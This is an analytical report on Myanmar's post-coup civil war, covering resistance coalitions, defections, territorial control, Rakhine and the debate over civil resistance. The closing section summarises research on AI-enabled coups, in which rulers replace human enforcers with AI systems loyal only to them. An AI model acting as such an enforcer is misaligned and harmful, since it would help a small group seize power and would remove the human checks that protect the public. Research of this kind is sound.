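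In its founding statement, *Announcement by the Steering Council* (2026), SCEF promises to lead the military and political activities of "all revolutionary forces" under the principle of "one policy, one strategy". The council wants to end the army's role in politics, abolish the 2008 constitution and put all armed forces under an elected civilian government. But the statement names no military commander and sets no penalty for a member that ignores a decision. The council's members promise collective leadership, as the C3C's founders did in 2021.

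In August the council chose the Kachin and Karen organisations as co-chairs and the NUG as secretary, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Resistance Coalition SCEF Expands as Central Bamar Regions Join*. This reflected the ethnic armies' greater military strength and may have eased fears of Bamar control. Resistance bodies from Sagaing and Mandalay agreed to join that month, which would bring the membership to eight. PDF commanders also planned to take a role in the council's military committee and announced a shift to a "strategic offensive", although ACLED saw resistance forces shifting away from the offensive that same month.

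The council made more progress in diplomacy. In July it met the special envoy of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, in Thailand, according to Burma News International's *Anti-Junta Alliance Warns ASEAN That Ending Violence Alone Won't Solve Myanmar Crisis*. It also talked to Mon and Pa-O groups about joining. Its online discussion with the Arakan Army's commander focused on flood relief in Rakhine, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Resistance Coalitions Meet to Streamline Strategy Amid Junta Pressure*.

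Even the Steering Council's members still did not all agree. On 30 July, after two years of work, the NUG, the committee of legislators, the consultative council and the Sagaing and Mandalay bodies approved a draft political agreement. Karen News' *Myanmar Resistance Coalition Finalizes ‘Common Political Agreement’ Draft to Counter Junta* (2026) does not list the Steering Council's four ethnic founders among the signatories.

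Neineh Plo, a Karenni member of the council's secretariat, acknowledged at a meeting in South Korea's parliament in November that some people saw the council as yet another acronym. He said major ethnic armies had not joined but could still cooperate with it from outside, the South Korean outlet OhmyNews reported. Such cooperation would help with a single operation, but it would not stop an army outside the council from making its own truce.

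### Was the resistance losing more people than the army?

The regime publicised a series of surrenders in 2026, and DVB reported others that neither side confirmed. The table combines two DVB articles, the one on Bo Nagar and *Surrenders and internal friction reported among resistance ranks in Sagaing Region* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Place | People surrendering | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
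| 18 February | Pale, Sagaing | Bo Nagar | surrender acknowledged by the NUG |
| 19 March | Mandalay | 453 men and 53 women | regime's claim, which opponents called propaganda |
| 7 September | Mandalay | 203 | pro-regime media |
| 23 September | Wetlet, Sagaing | over 30 | DVB, with comment from a PDF member |
| 25 September | Taungoo, Bago | 23 | regime's claim |
| Late September to early October | Shwebo, Monywa and Chaung-U, Sagaing | about 60 | source close to the PDF |

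A PDF battalion commander in Monywa district, Wai Zin Aung, reportedly surrendered on 30 September after stealing 15 million kyat and a gun from his unit. The PDF warned people in Chaung-U to expect more air strikes because he might have passed on information.

Quarrels within the resistance seem to explain several of these cases better than any new loyalty to the regime. Bo Nagar was avoiding arrest, and the source close to the PDF said the 60 in Sagaing had "friction" with NUG battalions. But the resistance had an interest in presenting people who left as criminals or troublemakers. The regime, meanwhile, claimed that the PDF had forcibly recruited the 23 who surrendered at Taungoo.

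The surrenders reported in the table total about 800 people in less than eight months, or just over 100 a month. The total would be slightly lower if the Wetlet group is part of the 60. The NUG counted 3,874 defectors from the army between July 2024 and August 2026, or about 150 a month. The army therefore appears to have lost more people to defection, but it was also larger. If it had 134,000 members, it lost about 0.11 per cent of them a month. The reported surrenders would be about 0.16 per cent a month of the 65,000 PDF troops estimated in 2022, or 0.11 per cent if the estimated 30,000 people in local defence forces are included. Without the disputed 506, the resistance's rate falls to between 0.04 and 0.07 per cent.

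These figures are too weak to settle the question. Each side supplied most of the numbers for the other's losses, the table is probably incomplete, and nobody knows how many fighters the resistance had by 2026. The comparison also leaves out desertion. The NUG counted about 20,000 deserters from the army over the same period, but no comparable count exists for PDF members who went home or crossed into Thailand.

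## Who holds which territory in 2026

By the end of June 2026 the army had retaken 22 of the 101 towns it had lost since the coup. ISP-Myanmar's *MAF’s Offensives Expand into FDI Territories* (2026) puts the recovered area at about 24,100 square kilometres, or 8.86 per cent of the lost land. The army has regained a larger share of towns than of land because it has concentrated on towns along the roads it needs for moving troops and on cutting its opponents' supply routes.

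### The map in late 2026

The regime holds Yangon, Mandalay, Naypyitaw, and the main towns and roads of Kayah State. It has regained the road from Mandalay to Lashio and the one from Myawaddy towards Kawkareik, which carries trade with Thailand. In Kachin State it still held Bhamo and the jade-mining town of Hpakant in June, according to Crisis Group, but Kachin forces dominated the countryside around Hpakant.

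The ethnic armies hold most of the borderlands. The Arakan Army has nearly all of Rakhine State and Paletwa in neighbouring Chin State. The Kachin have the rare-earth mines around Pangwa, and the Karen National Union holds much of the countryside near Thailand. The Kokang, Ta'ang and Wa armies govern large parts of Shan State but are not fighting the regime.

Groups aligned with the NUG mainly hold countryside in Sagaing, Magway and Mandalay regions and in parts of the south-east. In January 2025 the NUG claimed full control of 95 of the country's 330 townships, according to BTI (2026), an international survey of governance. That total probably includes many townships that ethnic armies run.

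Much of the rest has no single ruler. In many townships the regime nominally controls the main town, while resistance groups control the villages and many of the roads.

### Why the estimates differ

ISP-Myanmar's *Regime Loses Control of an Estimated 38 Percent of Territory* (2026) estimates that resistance forces held at least 256,000 square kilometres and 87 towns at the end of 2025. *Misreading Myanmar's War* (Myers 2026) puts their share at between a third and a half of the country. The rest is not necessarily under the regime's control. A 2024 BBC investigation, cited in CFR's *Civil War in Myanmar*, found that the military held 21 per cent of the territory and its opponents 42 per cent, leaving 37 per cent that neither side firmly held.

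The NUG has claimed that it and the ethnic armies hold more than 60 per cent of the territory. According to Burma News International, NUG spokesperson Nay Phone Latt reached that figure by adding up "controlled", "administrative" and "liberated" areas. A village with an NUG administrator could count towards the total even if soldiers regularly passed through it.

The regime's claims can differ just as widely from its opponents' estimates. In February 2023 it admitted that more than a third of townships were not under its full control, according to International Intrigue's *Is the tide of Myanmar’s war turning?*. This implies that it claimed full control of at most about 220 of the 330 townships. Five months earlier, the Special Advisory Council for Myanmar's *Effective Control in Myanmar* (2022) had found just 72 under "stable junta control", meaning that the regime did not have to actively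 defend its forces and main infrastructure there.

The council sorted all 330 townships into eight categories. Adding its categories together one at a time shows how the regime's share grows as the definition loosens:

| What counts as regime control | Townships | Share of townships | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable control only | 72 | 22% | 17% |
| Also townships it holds through local militias | 93 | 28% | 25% |
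| Also townships where its forces are under regular attack | 203 | 62% | 48% |
| Also townships where the resistance holds some growing territory | 235 | 71% | 58% |

Most of the gap between 72 and 220 comes from the 110 townships where resistance groups regularly attacked the regime's forces. The regime could count these townships as its own because it had soldiers there, but the council considered the regime's government there to be collapsing. The council supports the NUG and has an interest in a strict definition of control, though the regime had just as much interest in a loose one.

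The Special Advisory Council for Myanmar's *Effective Control in Myanmar 2024 Update* (2024) found that townships under stable regime control covered 14 per cent of the land in March 2024 but had 32 per cent of the population. In 2022, the figures were 17 per cent and 21 per cent. The regime had lost countryside while tightening its hold on Yangon, where the number of townships under its stable control rose from 11 to 30. Townships at least 90 per cent under resistance control covered 34 per cent of the land and had 12 per cent of the population. These population figures come from the 2014 census, so they do not account for people who have since fled.

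The council also counts the Wa as resistance because they reject the 2008 constitution, even though they have a ceasefire. A count of only the groups fighting the army would leave them out.

Counts of recaptured towns also vary. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta’s Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns* (2026) counted 17 by mid-May, ISP-Myanmar 22 by the end of June, and ACLED about 27 by July. The later dates explain part of the increase. But ISP-Myanmar counts one more town than Myanmar Peace Monitor for both 2024 and 2025, so the two groups must use somewhat different rules.

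### Living under each kind of rule

In areas the regime holds or contests, the army's party, the USDP, has become the main provider of local administration. According to Michaels, it has also supplied tens of thousands of conscripts, so residents may depend on the same network that recruits for the army to handle their official business. In 2026 a war in the Middle East caused severe fuel shortages and price rises. The military had priority for fuel, and many civilians had to buy it on the black market.

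ACLED found in late 2025 that most residents of recaptured areas were still displaced, and that those who had returned had few services. Troops were still burning houses in villages. Radio Free Asia counted at least 17,136 homes burned between January and November 2026, in a report carried by Eurasia Review as *Myanmar Military's Arson Campaign Continues Despite Transition To Civilian Government* (2026). That is about 1,560 a month, compared with fewer than 900 a month in the first eight months of 2025.

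The NUG's allies are trying to build regional governments in the same countryside. Sagaing has an interim government and Mandalay a governing council, and Magway is forming an executive. Attacks and displacement have slowed this work, according to *Myanmar's Fragmented Future*, a brief by Sumlut and Zulueta-Fülscher for the democracy organisation International IDEA. The brief also reports allegations of corruption and of taxes that local bodies do not properly account for. Yangon has interim arrangements too, but they are largely symbolic because the resistance holds no territory there.

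Most of the older ethnic armies govern through systems they built long before the coup. The Kachin organisation pays for its administration and its war partly by taxing the jade trade at checkpoints. In Chin and Karenni areas, newer bodies have begun to apply interim constitutions and are revising some of them to include local minorities.

Life under an ethnic army can be as harsh as life under the regime. Michaels reports that the Kokang army has shot protesters, conscripted children, restricted the internet and executed prisoners in public. It has also expelled Bamar residents and sold displaced people's property to Chinese businesses. The Ta'ang army has imposed its own culture on other ethnic groups and taken over local resources. Both armies have expanded mining to pay for the war. On 31 May 2026, an accidental explosion connected with this mining killed or injured dozens of civilians.

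### The Arakan Army's Rakhine

Rakhine is the closest the war has come to producing a new state. The Arakan Army started trying to replace the government's administration there in 2019, two years before the coup. The Tatmadaw arrested so many people it suspected of links to the group that local courts could not keep up. It then asked for martial law, but Suu Kyi's government refused.

By late 2025 the Arakan Army held about 90 per cent of Rakhine State, according to RSIS. The regime kept only the state capital Sittwe, the port of Kyaukphyu and the island of Manaung. The Arakan Army wants a confederation that would give Rakhine more independence than the federal union the NUG has promised.

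The Arakan Army already uses many of a state's powers over its people. It drafts adults, has barred them from leaving, and is forming village militias. It tightly controls the local press and has threatened civil society groups that criticise it. Crisis Group nevertheless finds that it has strong local support. This is plausible among ethnic Rakhine people who had long wanted autonomy, but critics have little chance to speak openly.

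The Rohingya have fared much worse. Michaels writes that the Arakan Army attacked them and that its repression helped drive 150,000 into Bangladesh in the 18 months to August 2025. The Tatmadaw worsened relations between the Rohingya and the Arakan Army by conscripting Rohingya to fight it. Rohingya armed groups are now also fighting the Arakan Army, and Michaels expects their insurgency to continue even if the regime falls.

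The regime blockades Rakhine and bombs it heavily. On 28 September 2026, aircraft hit the area around a market and a bridge in Kyauktaw, killing at least 50 civilians, according to the Rakhine news agency DMG. On 1 November, a strike on a makeshift maternity clinic in Mrauk-U killed five people, including a newborn. Two attacks in six weeks on a camp for displaced people in Ponnagyun killed a total of 18 people. Ajker Patrika, a Bangladeshi newspaper, collected these reports from The Irrawaddy and other sources.

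The Arakan Army has been unable to take coastal Sittwe or Kyaukphyu. In July it fought its way to two villages about nine miles north of Sittwe, according to Burma News International's *AA Offensive Reaches Outskirts of Rakhine Capital Sittwe* (2026). Burma News International's *Heavy Fighting Enters Second Week Along Strategic Sittwe-Ponnagyun Axis* (2026) reported that the regime sent thousands of troops in September to break through the Arakan Army's lines on the edge of neighbouring Ponnagyun.

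The fighting at Kyaukphyu has also spread, but neither side has won. From May it was mostly around one small town and a naval station, and in late July it reached several more villages, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar's Kyaukphyu Battlefront Expands as Arakan Army and Junta Clash* (2026). In September, military sources said the Arakan Army had stopped a junta column advancing from near a naval station (Burma News International, *Arakan Army Repels Junta Advances as Clashes Intensify Near Strategic Myanmar Port*, 2026).

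The regime is also trying to re-enter Rakhine over the mountains from Magway. On 26 November about 400 soldiers tried to reach Nat Yay Kan, a hill base that the Arakan Army has surrounded. A local military source told DVB that the attempt failed and that the Arakan Army had recovered about 30 bodies. Days later, another source told DVB that the army had lost about five temporary camps on a nearby road. The accounts are not independent, but both put the fighting on the Magway side or in the hills, far from the Rakhine towns the regime wants to retake.

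The regime and the Arakan Army have had informal contacts about a ceasefire. According to Crisis Group, the regime reportedly wanted several southern townships returned, while the Arakan Army had demanded that the military leave the state altogether.

### The election and the new government

The regime held its election in three rounds between December 2025 and January 2026, with voting in 236 of 330 townships. That total is close to the number under the loosest definition of regime control in the table above, and it also overstates the regime's reach, because in many constituencies officials opened only a few polling stations, all in urban areas. The authorities put turnout at 54 per cent, but they left out voters in places where they had cancelled the poll.

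The election commission had dissolved Suu Kyi's party for refusing to register under new rules. It also dissolved the National Democratic Force, even though its chairman had sat on the junta, alleging that the party had too few members and offices. Thet Thet Khine, a former junta minister, could not stand because the authorities said she had an overdue business loan. The USDP's 339 seats and the military's reserved quarter gave the army and its party over 86 per cent of parliament.

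Sources close to Min Aung Hlaing and the USDP told Michaels that he had tried to limit the party's victory, and that its leaders had talked of blocking his presidency. Parliament elected him on 3 April. He gave most cabinet posts to ministers from the junta and retired officers loyal to him, leaving the USDP minor portfolios such as tourism and youth affairs. The party's leader, Khin Yi, became speaker of the lower house, a post that an earlier USDP speaker had used to challenge a president.

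The regime also made some concessions. On 2 March it freed just over 10,000 prisoners, according to Michaels. Courts had convicted more than 7,000 of them under the counter-terrorism law. The regime also pardoned about 12,500 people who were still facing charges.

### Peace talks and new offensives

In April 2026 the new government announced a 100-day peace plan. When it expired on 31 July, 13 armed groups were in the talks, but none of them was then fighting the army. Min Aung Hlaing has since promised a peace conference in February 2028 and says he wants the fighting to end within his five-year term.

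The army opened new operations in Chin, Kachin, Kayin and Rakhine states. In April, after six months of shelling, air strikes and infantry assaults, it retook Falam, a Chin town the resistance had held for almost a year. On 20 June it took Khampat, a centre of trade with India. ISP-Myanmar finds that under the new president the army has prioritised areas with foreign investment. In late June, days after officials agreed with Russia to build a power plant at Dawei in the far south, the military pledged to clear resistance groups from the area. According to ACLED, about 700 soldiers then advanced through nearby villages and killed civilians.

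The army is also trying to take territory before April 2027, when the regime plans to hold by-elections in places where it could not hold the first vote. In November it captured an NUG command headquarters on the Mon–Bago border. But on 19 November Kachin forces and their allies took three army outposts near Momeik, one of the towns the Ta'ang had handed back, according to a Burmese-language report by DVB.

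### The dead and the displaced

The UN estimates that the war has killed at least 100,000 people and displaced millions, Reuters reported in The Straits Times in early December 2026. By May 2024, at least 2.7 million people had fled their homes but remained in Myanmar.

The NUG claims that more than 20,000 regime soldiers died between July 2024 and August 2026 and about 10,000 were wounded, according to DVB. Armies normally have more wounded than dead, so the NUG has probably missed many of the wounded, overcounted the dead, or both.

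### Is the army winning?

The pace of the army's advance is the best evidence that it is winning. The army retook four towns in 2024, ten in 2025 and eight in the first six months of 2026, by ISP-Myanmar's count. Michaels thought in April that the war was moving in the army's favour.

Myers calls the war a new stalemate. He notes that many resistance units scattered into the countryside before the army could destroy them, and that their return to guerrilla tactics has slowed some of the army's advances. ACLED likewise expects a long war of attrition in which the army keeps the upper hand without winning decisively. At 16 towns a year, the army would need about five more years to retake the remaining 79. Even that estimate assumes that the Arakan Army's towns will be no harder to take than Falam, and the army regained three of the first 22 towns through Chinese mediation.

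It was easier to argue in 2024 that the resistance was slowly gaining the advantage. That year, the Special Advisory Council found that the regime had not gained stable control of any township where the resistance held territory in 2022. The argument now rests mainly on the army's long-term weaknesses, such as its need for imported fuel and weapons and the emigration of potential recruits.

So far, however, the army seems able to replace its losses. The NUG's own figures for deaths, injuries, desertions and defections add up to about 54,000 men in 26 months, or about 2,100 a month, while the army was drafting around 4,800 a month over the same period. Counting men who were captured or discharged would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

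The evidence suggests that the army is winning back towns in the centre and south-east, where its opponents are short of ammunition and often fight alone. It has mostly stopped losing ground to the Arakan Army and the Kachin, who have their own income and experienced troops, but has regained little.

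## What the cases show about resistance to a loyal army

The army has lost and regained many towns since the coup, but no whole battalion is confirmed to have changed sides. The seven episodes in the table overlap and involve the same army, so they are not independent tests. They still show what the regime got from soldiers who kept obeying and what it had to find elsewhere.

| Episode | What the resistance tried | What loyal soldiers made possible | What limited the regime | What it used instead | Result |
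|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes and marches, 2021 | Stopping the state's work and winning soldiers over | Shootings and night raids in the cities | Too few staff for banks, hospitals and railways | Dismissals, evictions, arrests | Marches faded, services stayed crippled, war began |
| Appeals to soldiers, from 2021 | Refuge and money for defectors | Surveillance and punishment of those who tried to leave | A shrinking army with few volunteers | Threats to families, police at the front | Thousands left, mostly one by one |
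| Village war, from 2021 | Ambushes by local groups | Raids on Bamar villages | Too few troops to stay, few informers | Burning, village militias | Countryside still contested |
| Operation 1027 and Lashio, 2023–24 | Joint attacks on isolated bases | A month-long defence of Lashio | Small garrisons, no mobile reserve | Air strikes, then conscription | Northern Shan largely lost |
| Rakhine, from 2023 | A separate Arakan Army campaign | Continued hold on Sittwe and Kyaukphyu | No secure road into the state | Blockade and bombing | Arakan Army holds about 90 per cent |
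| Northern truces, 2025 | Keeping the captured towns | Troops ready to reoccupy Lashio | No force able to retake Lashio alone | Chinese pressure | Lashio, Mogok and Momeik returned |
| Counter-offensives, 2025–26 | Holding towns against assault | Regulars to command the conscripts | Unwilling recruits, weak administration | Conscripts, drones, jammers | Slow gains in the centre and south-east |

The army's loyalty kept the regime in power in every episode, but the regime never had enough soldiers. Loyalty also didn't help a column from Yangon identify which Sagaing villagers were feeding the resistance. Conscripts and aircraft made up for much of the shortage of infantry, and militias supplied some local knowledge.

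The regime found it much harder to replace people's consent to being governed. It could govern without it where troops were close enough to enforce orders such as the conscription quotas. Elsewhere it could not run schools or clinics, though it could bomb those its opponents ran.

### What the cross-national data measure

People's Goal cited the claim that substantial military defections make a movement 46 times more likely to succeed. The claim comes from Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to change a regime, end an occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that standard, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones.

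The figure of 46 is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), not of probabilities. Leaving partial successes aside, defections would raise a campaign's chance of success from 10 per cent to about 84 per cent, or from 50 per cent to about 98 per cent.

The figure also applies only to nonviolent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth classed a campaign as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence, as Myanmar's resistance did once the People's Defence Forces were fighting. They found that defection had no significant effect for violent campaigns. They also counted only large, systematic breakdowns in obedience as defection, not routine individual departures, so the soldiers who slipped away to Karen territory one at a time would probably not count.

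Another problem is that the data record whether soldiers defected by the end of a campaign, but not when. An army that changes sides in the last week therefore counts the same as one that makes victory possible. Peace Science Digest describes research in which soldiers consider who is likely to win and may then "bandwagon" with the uprising. Similarly, more frontline soldiers in Myanmar defected in 2023 as the resistance advanced. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish cause and effect.

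Other researchers dispute the overall advantage of nonviolence, and much of the argument concerns *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), the book that followed the article. Dworschak (2023) reran the book's eight main statistical models in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*. In three of them, the separate effect of nonviolence was not significant, although the book had marked it as significant based on a joint test with the number of participants. He also argues that historians tend to overlook peaceful movements that fail early. On average, adding one failed nonviolent campaign to the data was enough to overturn the main result.

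In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further and say that the book misreported some results, but add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists an August 2026 working paper in which the two call the evidence for nonviolent resistance "surprisingly strong".

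The dispute makes it unsafe to claim that peaceful methods would have doubled the chances of Myanmar's opposition. It matters less for the question of what happens when an army stays loyal, because even the 2008 figures give no simple answer. Defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones, so many movements won without them.

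### Why generals defend a ruler or drop him

Several comparative studies explain an army's choices by how the ruler treats its officers. Neu (2018) finds that a military is more likely to defect if the dictator has damaged its ability to do its job, for example by promoting officers for loyalty, dividing it into factions or building rival forces. Large protests also make defection more likely. Neu (2021) tests a related argument on civil resistance campaigns against authoritarian governments from 1950 to 2011 and finds that a dictator's personal control of the security forces raises the risk of disloyalty.

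Terence Lee's *Defect or Defend* (2014) makes a similar argument about Asia. In the Philippines in 1986 and Indonesia in 1998, personal rule had given some officers reasons to abandon the president. In China in 1989 and Myanmar in 2007, where leaders shared power through institutions, the army defended the government. By this argument, Myanmar's army was likely to stay united in February 2021 because it governed as an institution and its officers shared the proceeds.

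The same theories gave reason to expect defections by 2024, because Min Aung Hlaing had jailed commanders, taken control of their businesses and promoted men without combat experience. His generals still did not defect. One reason may be that these studies mostly concern protests by crowds of civilians, while a discontented general in 2024 had to consider that defecting could mean surrendering power to armies that had been killing his men for three years.

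Zoltan Barany's *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016) gives great weight to an army's internal cohesion, but also considers how the state treats its soldiers and whether they are volunteers or conscripts. His approach fits 2021 well, because a cohesive army of career soldiers with a long record of repression was unlikely to side with protesters. It would also have suggested that the army would become less loyal after the 2024 draft, since conscripts have closer ties to civilians. Desertion did increase, but the conscripts served among regulars who threatened to shoot them, and no unit is reported to have mutinied.

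Aurel Croissant, David Kuehn and Tanja Eschenauer study the "dictator's endgame", in which generals facing mass protest can repress it, side with the opposition or remove the ruler. Myanmar's generals were the government, so joining the protesters would have meant giving up their own power. A coup within the army would have threatened that power much less. Some insiders considered a change of leader after Laukkai fell, but no coup followed. Such a coup was probably always more likely than a general defecting to the NUG with his division, though it might have left the army in power.

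The way the security forces were organised also helped the regime. According to Peace Science Digest, security forces are more likely to defect when a ruler divides them to check one another than when they are divided by task. Myanmar's police and army had different jobs, and the commander-in-chief chose the minister in charge of the police, so protesters had no rival force to win over.

### Could the resistance win without defectors?

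Events in Rakhine are the best evidence that armed resistance could defeat a loyal army, at least in part of the country. The Arakan Army took almost the whole state from soldiers who were still obeying orders. The Kokang army also captured Laukkai and Lashio without the help of defecting units.

But all these victories were in the borderlands. No resistance force has taken Yangon, Mandalay or Naypyitaw, where the regime has its best roads, air bases and reserves. To capture them without help from inside the army, the resistance would have needed artillery and air defence that it never had in quantity. The NUG tried to buy some of this help. Strangio reported in *Myanmar's Anti-Coup Resistance Looks to Tatmadaw Defections, Sabotage* that in April 2022 it offered $500,000 to any airman or sailor who defected with an aircraft or naval vessel, $300,000 for disabling a parked fighter jet and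 $100,000 for defecting with a tank. The air force flew far more strikes after that.

The resistance could therefore defeat the army locally without defections, and the cross-national figures do not suggest that defections are always necessary to win nationally. In Myanmar, defection was probably the easiest way to threaten the capital, but there were others, including a slow collapse of the mobile divisions, which the Chinese government thought possible in August 2024.

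A peaceful movement can also win over civil servants instead of soldiers. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that this happened in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe. Myanmar's strikers tried it on a huge scale, but the army did not depend on them for its money or weapons. For the strikes to succeed, soldiers only had to stop shooting, not join the opposition. Tunisia's commanders reportedly stopped shooting in 2011, according to openDemocracy.

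A split in the army would also have carried risks for whoever took power, because officers who have brought down a government know how to do it again. In a study of nonviolent revolutions from 1945 to 2013, Ashley finds that security-force defection made later coups and civil wars more likely.

### Did taking up arms bind the soldiers together?

One argument against the armed struggle is that it makes soldiers afraid to defect. Stephan and Chenoweth reason that soldiers close ranks when someone is trying to kill them, and that those who defect to an armed group must worry that it will torture or kill them. New Mandala reports that as defections slowed, Myanmar's army used this fear by spreading messages suggesting that resistance forces were killing defectors. Assassinations of alleged informers, and videos of fighters mistreating captured militiamen, made such messages easier to believe.

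E-International Relations' review of *Why Civil Resistance Works* cites Syria, where a peaceful uprising turned to arms and a brutal civil war followed. Myanmar went through a similar sequence, but the order of events alone cannot show that the resistance's turn to arms kept the soldiers loyal.

In Myanmar, most units had already obeyed orders to fire on unarmed crowds by the end of March 2021, before the NUG founded the People's Defence Forces. Those weeks were the best chance for nonviolent resistance to divide the army. The 2021 movement had several advantages that Stephan and Chenoweth thought the 1988 uprising lacked: it did not depend on one leader, it reached nearly every town, and its supporters published pictures of the killings within hours.

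The pace of defection does not fit the argument well either. Based on successive counts, defections peaked at about 240 a month around the time of the NUG's declaration of war. The exact rates are unreliable because the counts come from different compilers. But the steep fall, to about 30 a month, came more than a year after the opposition took up arms, when the army was tightening its controls and defectors were running out of money and places to live.

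News of a safer exit seems to have revived soldiers' interest in defecting. When Australian media reported in 2022 that Australia had given protection visas to Tatmadaw defectors, Nyi Thuta said hundreds of serving soldiers contacted him within three days. Enquiring was far easier than escaping, and he had a strong incentive to play up the interest. Still, if he was even roughly right, many soldiers were open to leaving after a year of war.

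The form of disloyalty may matter more than the number of defectors. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2026) finds that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk orders, criticise the regime or withdraw their support. Desertion and changing sides are more common in violent campaigns, which have different consequences for soldiers who fight and for those who leave.

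Myanmar is a new test of this theory, because Stephan and Chenoweth's data end in 2006 and a related dataset, in *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026), ends in 2013. Myanmar fits the theory quite well. Policemen marched with demonstrators in February 2021, whereas the later war produced tens of thousands of deserters but little open criticism from those still serving.

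Armed resistance therefore probably made defection easier for privates and harder for battalion commanders. Privates now had somewhere to flee and allies to take them in. A commander would have had to entrust himself and his men to people they had been fighting. Only commanders could have brought over whole units, but they had shown little sign of doing so when the crowds were unarmed.

### Allies, weapons and China

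Myers attributes the regime's recovery mainly to divisions in the resistance, its shortage of arms and Chinese intervention. He considers Chinese intervention the most important because it made the other two worse. He treats conscription and drones as lesser causes.

His explanation of the arms shortage shows how these causes worked together. The Wa obtained weapons from China and passed them to the Three Brotherhood armies, which supplied the People's Defence Forces. Local militias as far away as Chin State became able to capture a town, as they did at Falam in April 2025. But China made the Wa stop supplying weapons, and when the army retook Falam a year after its capture, the retreating fighters blamed a lack of ammunition. Myers dates the Wa's compliance to early 2025, although they announced it only that August, so the supply may have dwindled before it officially ended.

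The strongest evidence for this view is that soldiers' loyalty changed much less than the army's fortunes. Commanders stayed loyal both when the army lost Lashio and when it retook Nawnghkio, so their loyalty cannot explain why defeat turned into recovery. The supply of ammunition, the number of conscripts and the number of enemies all changed in between. The army's poor results against the Arakan Army and the Kachin also support this view.

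Stephan and Chenoweth's results give the argument weak support. The odds of success were nearly three times as high for violent campaigns that received open material help from a foreign state, whereas foreign military aid to the government made no significant difference. Myanmar's resistance had no such sponsor. But the data only record open aid to one side, and would not show whether a neighbour had cut off the rebels' ammunition and closed their border crossings.

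The army's unity did not change during the war, but it may still have been necessary for the regime's survival. China could return Lashio to the regime only because the army still had divisions ready to drive in and hold it. Conscripts needed regular officers to train and threaten them. If several regional commanders had gone over to the resistance in the summer of 2024, a blockade of Kokang would probably have come too late to help the regime.

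The army's loyalty also explains the regime's survival in 2021 much better than Chinese support does. Beijing was keeping its distance from Min Aung Hlaing, most ethnic armies had not joined a common offensive, and labour strikes were hurting the regime more than the new armed groups were. From late 2023, the outcomes of more battles depended on allies and ammunition.

### If the opposition had kept to strikes and protests

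A longer peaceful struggle would have had advantages. The bank strike had hit a part of the economy that soldiers could not run at gunpoint. Without assassinations and ambushes, the army would have found it harder to portray its opponents as terrorists. The size of the protests also seemed to be an advantage. According to Levine's notes on the book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, members of the security forces defected in 60 per cent of the larger nonviolent campaigns.

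COVID-19, dismissals and the shootings were already weakening the strikes and marches before the NUG declared war in September 2021. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, nonviolent campaigns became somewhat less likely to achieve full success the longer they lasted. In September 1988 the army broke a general strike by taking power and shooting unarmed protesters. Opposition leaders had by then fallen out over who would run the new government, and only a few hundred air force men had briefly joined the protesters.

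More money might have kept people on strike longer. The NUG claimed that 410,000 civil servants were on strike, and some of them received 50,000 to 100,000 kyat a month. Paying all of them that much would have cost about $74 million to $148 million a year at the exchange rate implied by black-market rifle prices in 2022, and more in dollars when the kyat was stronger. The NUG had reported raising about $89 million by June 2022, which could perhaps have paid for much of a year's strike, but not for an army as well.

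No one had the authority to keep the country peaceful. The NUG did not control most of the groups arming in Sagaing and Kayah, and villagers whose houses soldiers had burned could make guns without its permission. The ethnic armies had been fighting for decades and would have kept pursuing their own aims. In 2021 some people hoped to combine armed and nonviolent methods. Naing Htoo Aung, the secretary of the NUG's defence ministry, told The Diplomat that the war declaration was "not for the military means only", and Nyi Thuta called defection the "least violent strategy" for beating the junta.

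Far fewer people would probably have died in a peaceful campaign than in the war, but the army would probably have kept control of the Bamar heartland. The war denied the army much of that countryside, and the people living there suffered terribly. It is much harder to judge whether a longer strike could eventually have produced a deal with new generals, because the commanders who might have made one never had to choose between their leader and an unarmed country that had stayed on strike for years.

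## How far the lesson carries over to automated enforcement

Myanmar's generals held their army together by threatening soldiers' families, letting officers profit from their posts and teaching that the country would fall apart without the army. Automated enforcement, in which machines carry out coercion and surveillance with few or no willing people to run them, might make these methods unnecessary if the machines were capable enough. Myanmar's regime is far from that point, but it has automated some of the work, and the war shows which of the regime's problems came from relying on human soldiers.

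### Could a ruler do without willing enforcers?

The idea dates back to at least 2016, when a Duck of Minerva blog post, *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, noted that most of the debate on autonomous weapons was about war and asked how authoritarian regimes might use them at home. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar took the idea further in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups. They argue that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so a very small group could seize power without anyone else's support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which cites their work, applies the point to dictators whose AI systems could perform the main functions of the state.

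*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two checks on government that automation weakens. Security forces can overthrow a government that harms the people they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. A state with advanced AI might also predict unrest and stop it early. In Myanmar both checks failed without such technology, since soldiers neither removed Min Aung Hlaing nor stood aside for the protesters.

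Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, objects that "seeing is not enforcing". AI may help a ruler find his opponents, but he still needs people to act on what it finds, and they can shirk, disobey or defect. The objection is strong for cameras and databases but weaker for armed machines, which could do some of the enforcing themselves.

### A model of cheaper repression

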